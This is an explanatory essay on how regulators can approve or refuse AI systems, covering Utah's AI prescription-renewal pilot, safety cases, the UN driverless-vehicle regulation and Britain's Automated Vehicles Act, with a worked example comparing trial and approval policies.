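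Doctronic must report every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. Each report must include excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic must also report any patient harm it learns of. Utah therefore receives information that the FDA does not routinely receive about software it does not oversee.

### The first results

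Before the launch, Utah had little evidence about renewals. According to Medical Economics (2026), officials said their decision drew partly on company data from 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should keep taking a drug. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills first.

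About three months after the launch, Utah said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results of the pilot's first five months, published in May. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information about the other six. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious with about nine of the 28 it passed on.

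Doctronic also reports a higher figure, 97%, which counts a recommendation as appropriate if either the first or a second doctor approved it, even if the other had doubts. A more cautious count, requiring both to approve, would be at most 91%. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

A larger limitation is that the doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient did not mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong. Their agreement shows that the AI reasons much as a doctor would from the same facts, but not that the facts are complete or that patients do well afterwards.

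### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the programme to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or no longer need the drug. Its chairman, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

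The American College of Physicians objected to any prescription renewal that a physician did not review at the time. Members of Utah's medical licensing board also worried about liability and heard that individual doctors could not opt their patients out, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The doctor's approval is a good answer for phase 1, but the board mainly objected to what would follow that phase.

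The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) makes a better case by comparing the AI with how patients actually get refills, not with a careful doctor who has the full record. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days' supply, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. Telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions for patients they don't know, and busy clinics may approve requests with little individual review. The memorandum cites an estimate that not taking prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a complete medical record could exclude many of the people the service might help most.

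The office acknowledged in its memorandum that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Missing test results also matter most in long-term treatment, which Doctronic handles. The office still recommended encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring them to, partly because the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. But in the same memorandum, it proposed blood tests or doctors' visits for several drugs still on the list and proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The state had approved the list before it identified these safeguards.

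Another reason the memorandum gives for continuing is that the safety of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence" and the pilot can supply the evidence. That is a reasonable argument for a small trial in which doctors check every case. It is a weaker argument for phase 3, in which most patients would have no such check, unless the earlier phases produce a convincing result.

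The office also found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", although the company had bought malpractice insurance for its AI. The office proposed deleting the clause and lifting a cap on damages that could be as low as $200. By July the state had removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and it later formed a working group with the medical board. The pilot was still in phase 1 about seven months after the launch.

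### What a state cannot waive

Utah can suspend its own laws but not the federal device rules. Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had asked the FDA for permission. In January the FDA declined to comment and said the issue was outside its purview, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might defer to the state, as it has over medical marijuana, or might eventually require authorisation.

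Under the decision-support criteria, whether Doctronic's software counts as a device could change during the pilot. In phase 1, a doctor can review the AI's recommendation before anything happens, so Doctronic can at least argue that the exclusion applies. In phase 2, the prescription goes to the pharmacy first, and no professional receives a recommendation to consider. Even if the software is identical in both phases, Doctronic would then need another reason why it is not a device, or would have to rely on the FDA choosing not to act.

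In autumn 2026, in a newer pilot, Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and similar topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, they review prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The system analyses photographs of the patient's face to choose among preapproved treatments. It therefore probably fails the first criterion, in which case even a doctor's approval of every prescription would not bring it within the exclusion. Utah's waiver cannot settle two questions that Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised: whether the product is a device and, if it needed FDA review, whether it had received permission before the pilot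 began.

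## Ways to give regulators grounds to refuse, and what they cost

Legislators can give a regulator a ground for refusal by making the applicant prove that its system is safe. Article 39 put that burden on Tesla in the Netherlands, but California's rules for passenger permits did not put it on Cruise. Under the newest rules for driverless cars, the applicant presents the proof in a safety case. Officials can then judge a system without a standard test, but they must decide what counts as convincing.

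### How a safety case works

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe three basic parts: a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. The authors also state what they are assuming. The firm with the delivery robot could write:

- Claim: on lit pavements, the robot will stop before it reaches a person lying on the ground.
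- Argument: it will stop in time if it notices the person from at least 3 metres away and can brake within 1 metre.
- Evidence: in 600 staged tests, it noticed a dummy from at least 3 metres every time. On wet stone it stopped within 0.8 metres.
- Assumption: nothing hides the person until the robot is closer than 3 metres.

A reviewer can question each part. By the 3/n rule, 600 successes still allow a miss rate of up to 1 in 200, and the firm chose the dummies and their positions. The assumption would fail for someone who has fallen and is lying behind a parked bicycle. The official could require the robot to slow down near obstructions, or refuse the licence and give a specific reason. The safety case leaves the official's original doubt unsettled but divides it into smaller questions, some of which the firm can answer with tests.

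Adler and Klaes prefer safety cases to the usual approach in machinery standards, which assign each safety function a level and list the measures required at that level. The standards leave out the reasons those measures make a machine safe, and those reasons may not hold for learned software. The most demanding level allows between 1 failure in 10,000 uses and 1 in 100,000, while learned classifiers commonly get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong. In a safety case, a developer would have to explain why the machine needs a learned component at all and how the rest of the machine limits the harm from that component's mistakes.

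Developers can also attach measurements to the claims and check them once the system is in use. If robots in service often came across people hidden behind bicycles, the firm would know that its assumption was wrong, perhaps before anyone was hurt.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation has two parallel texts. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including Japan and most of Europe. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States would have to put into effect through their own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*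 (2026) explains.

Regulation 185 could take effect at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

A manufacturer will have to run an audited safety management system throughout the life of its driving system and show that its tests, including simulations, are credible (UN News, 2026). It will also have to submit a safety case and report on how its vehicles perform in use. The driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already set a similar requirement for fully automated vehicles in the EU.

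An authority can therefore refuse a manufacturer whose safety case does not convince it, but the regulation sets few fixed thresholds. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the regulation relies less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under proposed guidance, manufacturers would explain how they compare their systems with a human driver, and authorities would not presume any approach to be better than another (GlobalAutoRegs). One company might compare crash rates, and another its car's reactions with a model of an attentive driver. Two authorities could reasonably disagree about which comparison is more convincing.

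Governments were already listing gaps in October. A British paper identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan proposed reviewing "end-to-end" systems like Tesla's because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The working group plans to continue until 2028.

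The regulation will not immediately change much in the United States. NHTSA is updating its guidance for developers and may include a chapter on safety cases. It is taking comments until July 2027. But the guidance is voluntary, so NHTSA could not refuse a car because its maker had ignored it.

### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if, in the minister's opinion, it can drive itself safely and legally. This wording is similar to that in the second delivery-robot town. But the minister also cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament has approved a statement of the principles for judging safety, so no vehicle can be approved without an agreed standard.

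The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2026, the ministry proposed adopting this minimum. Its consultation document, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), argues that a stricter standard would go beyond the UN regulation and delay the safety benefits. It also points out that careful and competent drivers are safer than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for a machine with better sensors than a person has.

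The ministry drafted ten principles, most of them about how a self-driving vehicle should behave. For instance, the vehicle should respond to hazards proactively, adapt to the weather and interact safely with emergency services. The ministry decided against a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because it expects early deployments to be too small to show statistically whether a system has met it.

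The ministry reasons that a vehicle that behaves like a careful and competent driver will be as safe as one. This is the least certain step, because good behaviour in a test predicts less about a learned system than about a person. The principles would give the minister good grounds to refuse a car that drives badly in a test, but they are less useful for deciding how many good test drives are enough to approve one.

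The minister can also suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation if it commits a traffic offence or no longer meets the safety test, and can suspend it on suspicion while investigating. The Act does not require anyone to show a significant number of failures first, whereas the American government must do so to force a recall.

Most of this is not yet in force. The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The part of the Act on passenger permits took effect on 15 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*), and Jones Day expects the whole Act to come into force from late 2027 (*Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, 2026).

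Until then, companies can apply to run pilots under older laws, using the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). They must submit a safety case, which officials review using the draft UN regulation as a guide. Companies must notify the government of certain incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 30 days. An applicant can propose a different assessment method if it explains why the listed one is unsuitable and how its own is equivalent.

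### What went wrong with the Nimrod's safety case

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and reached a very hot pipe.

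BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

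He wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of defending a conclusion. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft, because a long document by outside consultants can hide a gap.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the more fundamental proposal that analysts try to show that a system is unsafe, since people tend to find what they are looking for. A regulator could apply this by paying a separate team to look for flaws in the safety case. For the delivery robot, the team would look for cases like the person behind the bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby have similarly proposed that the people who write a safety case record in it each serious reason for doubt and how they answered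 it.

These proposals make it more likely that someone will notice a bad argument, but they don't establish how good an argument must be. Adler and Klaes discussed safety cases at a workshop with industry, insurers and standards experts, and found no objective criteria for accepting one, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same case. They also cite research that found no plausible justification for relying on current methods of calculating confidence in such arguments.

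Templates might reduce the disagreement. The University of York's *How to achieve safe, trusted, and resilient autonomous systems* (2022) describes "safety case patterns", which set out how a certain kind of test result should lead to a certain level of confidence. These would make applications easier to compare, but a company can fill in a template as mechanically as the Nimrod's hazards were listed, so someone still has to read the completed safety case sceptically.

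### Early deployment or precaution

Regulators with stronger grounds for refusal will keep out some safe systems as well as dangerous ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on whether refusing a safe system does more harm than approving a dangerous one.

The best-known case for early deployment is *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves (2017). It compares releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of 500 simulated futures, because people keep dying in ordinary crashes while regulators wait for safer cars. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

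The policy requires the regulator to know that the cars are 10% safer, which no feasible road test could confirm beforehand. A regulator following it might therefore admit cars that are 10% more dangerous. Early deaths could also cause a backlash that delays better systems. Many of the people at risk, such as pedestrians, would not have agreed to take part.

The precautionary argument starts from that uncertainty. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992 for environmental policy, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Applied to driverless cars, the argument is that the maker should have to prove the cars are safe before the public is exposed to them. One reason for caution is that a bad software update can put the same fault in every car in a fleet at once, whereas bad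 human drivers make their mistakes separately. A large fleet may also be hard to remove once people depend on it.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Here, doing nothing means leaving the driving to people, and Waymo's cars already appear to injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Each year's delay in approving a comparable system would probably lead to injuries that it would have prevented, although nobody could identify the people it would have spared. A strict principle could also permanently block a system whose safety only wide use can show, because the regulator would demand that evidence before allowing wide use.

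### A billion kilometres a year

An invented example shows how much depends on what the regulator can learn. Suppose people in some region drive a billion kilometres a year and cause 5 deaths. A company offers a system that could do all this driving. From the evidence so far, there is a 70% chance that it is good and would cause 2.5 deaths a year, and a 30% chance that it is dangerous and would cause 10.

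With full approval, the expected number of deaths is

0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.75 a year

This is slightly better than 5, so a regulator who had to make a permanent decision should approve, despite a 30% chance that deaths would double.

Now suppose that a one-year trial would reveal which kind of system it is. The regulator would then approve the good system and keep human drivers instead of the dangerous one, so the expected number of deaths in later years would be

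0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.25 a year

Compared with permanent full approval, the trial would save 1.5 lives in each later year. It would lead to about 0.25 more deaths in the trial year, because people would still do most of the driving.

A realistic trial would not distinguish the two systems so clearly, at least from deaths. If it covered 50 million kilometres, 5% of the total, the good system would cause 0.125 deaths on average and the dangerous one 0.5. The dangerous system would cause no deaths 61% of the time, and the good one 88% of the time. A trial without a death would therefore lower the chance that the system is dangerous only from 30% to 23%. If the regulator approved the system when the trial had no deaths and refused it otherwise, the expected number of deaths in later years would fall only to about 4.37.

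Injuries would provide much clearer evidence than deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figures show about 70 reported injuries for every death. At that ratio, the good system would cause about 9 injuries during the trial and the dangerous one about 35. A regulator who refused approval after 20 or more injuries would make the wrong decision less than 1% of the time with either system. Getting equally good evidence from deaths would take a trial of 3.5 billion kilometres.

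This works only if the system's crashes are about as severe as those of human drivers. A system that was four times as likely to kill the people it injured would produce the same 9 injuries as the good one but still cause 10 deaths a year. The regulator would therefore need data such as impact speeds, near misses and hard braking to check that the injury count was not misleading.

| Policy | Expected deaths, first year | First year if the system is dangerous | Expected deaths, each later year |
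|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Approve permanently | 4.75 | 10 | 4.75 |
| Trial, judged on deaths | 4.99 | 5.25 | 4.37 |
| Trial, judged on injuries | 4.99 | 5.25 | About 3.25 |
| Approve fully, judge on injuries and withdraw if dangerous | 4.75 | 10 | About 3.25 |

The last policy has the lowest expected number of deaths, so a trial saves no lives on average if the regulator can reverse a full approval after a year. This supports Kalra and Groves. But a trial limits the damage if the system turns out to be dangerous, and regulators may find it very hard to withdraw a system that does all of a region's driving. The result also depends on the 70% and 30% chances, which a real regulator would have to estimate from a safety case. If the two chances were equal, full approval would mean 6.25 expected deaths in the first year, and the trial would be clearly better.

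### Staged permits, expiry dates, data and a general power to refuse

Each of four legal powers could help a regulator act on such evidence.

| Power | What it adds | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged permits | Limits the harm while evidence accumulates | Delays a safe system, and needs a rule for moving to the next stage |
| Expiry dates | Make the company apply again, with new evidence | Discourage investment, and renewal can become routine |
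| Mandatory data sharing | Supplies the injury counts and distances | Exposes commercial information, and companies may classify incidents differently |
| General power to refuse for safety | Covers dangers that nobody foresaw | Decisions become harder to predict, and officials may not use it |

Britain will combine the first two for its passenger permits. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026), permits may last up to five years, but the first will run for about 12 to 18 months. Of the 137 people and organisations that answered a question about shorter initial permits, 86 supported them. One private-hire operator objected to any time limit, because regulators of water and energy companies usually grant open-ended licences. A bus or coach operator thought five years was reasonable, since companies need time to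 recover their investment. Some individuals argued that long permits could entrench flawed systems.

Whether 15 months is long enough depends on the size of the fleet. In the invented example, 100 cars that each drove 100,000 kilometres a year would cover 12.5 million kilometres in that time. The good system would injure about 2 people and the dangerous one about 9. If the regulator refused renewal after five or more injuries, it would wrongly refuse the good system about 7% of the time and wrongly renew the dangerous one about 6% of the time. The injury count would therefore be useful evidence, but a fleet this small could not distinguish a system slightly safer than human drivers from one slightly more dangerous.

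An expiry date also means that the company has to build a case for renewing its permit, whereas the agency would have to build a case for revoking a permanent one. But this helps only if the agency can lawfully refuse renewal for poor performance. If the renewal criteria were the same paper requirements that Cruise met in 2023, requiring renewal every year could have no effect on safety.

Data sharing is probably the least burdensome of the four and makes the others more useful. The data must include distances driven, which NHTSA's crash reporting order does not require, and use common definitions, which RDW's "relevant incidents" lacked. The British Act lets the minister demand information to check whether a vehicle still meets the safety test. Companies will want to protect trade secrets, but a regulator can publish injury counts and distances without publishing software.

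A general power to refuse approval on safety grounds would most directly fill the gap that the York programme described. It could also make decisions less fair, because an official could refuse a good system out of excessive caution or under pressure from a competitor, and a company could not know beforehand what it had to prove. Requiring officials to give reasons, as American courts have done, would limit this unfairness, as would special conditions that name the missing evidence before the decision. Such a power does not guarantee that an agency will act. California's utilities commission had the power to change its criteria or suspend Cruise's permit, but it approved the expansion.

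### Whether regulators have the staff

Reviewing a safety case takes more judgement than applying a test with a pass mark, because the case can run to hundreds of pages of argument about software that the reviewers did not build. Adler and Klaes report shortages of specialists in safety assurance and in data science, and say that people with a rich background in both are extremely rare. Regulators have to compete with the companies they regulate to hire such people.

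The FAA had too few people to check Boeing's work on the 737 MAX closely. In 2023, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA was missing its own deadlines for defect investigations. These cases don't show how many reviewers a safety case requires, but an agency that gains the power to refuse applications without the staff to use it may approve whatever it cannot fault, or leave applications waiting.

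Fees could pay for more reviewers, though companies may resist them, as Tesla did in the Netherlands. Britain will not charge for its passenger permits at first. Countries can also share the work. Governments set up a workshop in October 2026 to compare how they interpret the UN regulation, which should help smaller agencies. But the British representative explained in January that a provision on the competencies of approval authorities applies only to those that grant approvals, not to those that accept them from abroad. A country could therefore admit a system without having anyone able to understand its safety case.

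Britain has also suggested letting authorities approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, so they need not repeat the assessment for every model that uses it. According to its paper, suppliers might withhold information from carmakers, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Reviewers would still have to check that a system approved in one vehicle detects its surroundings, brakes and steers properly in another.
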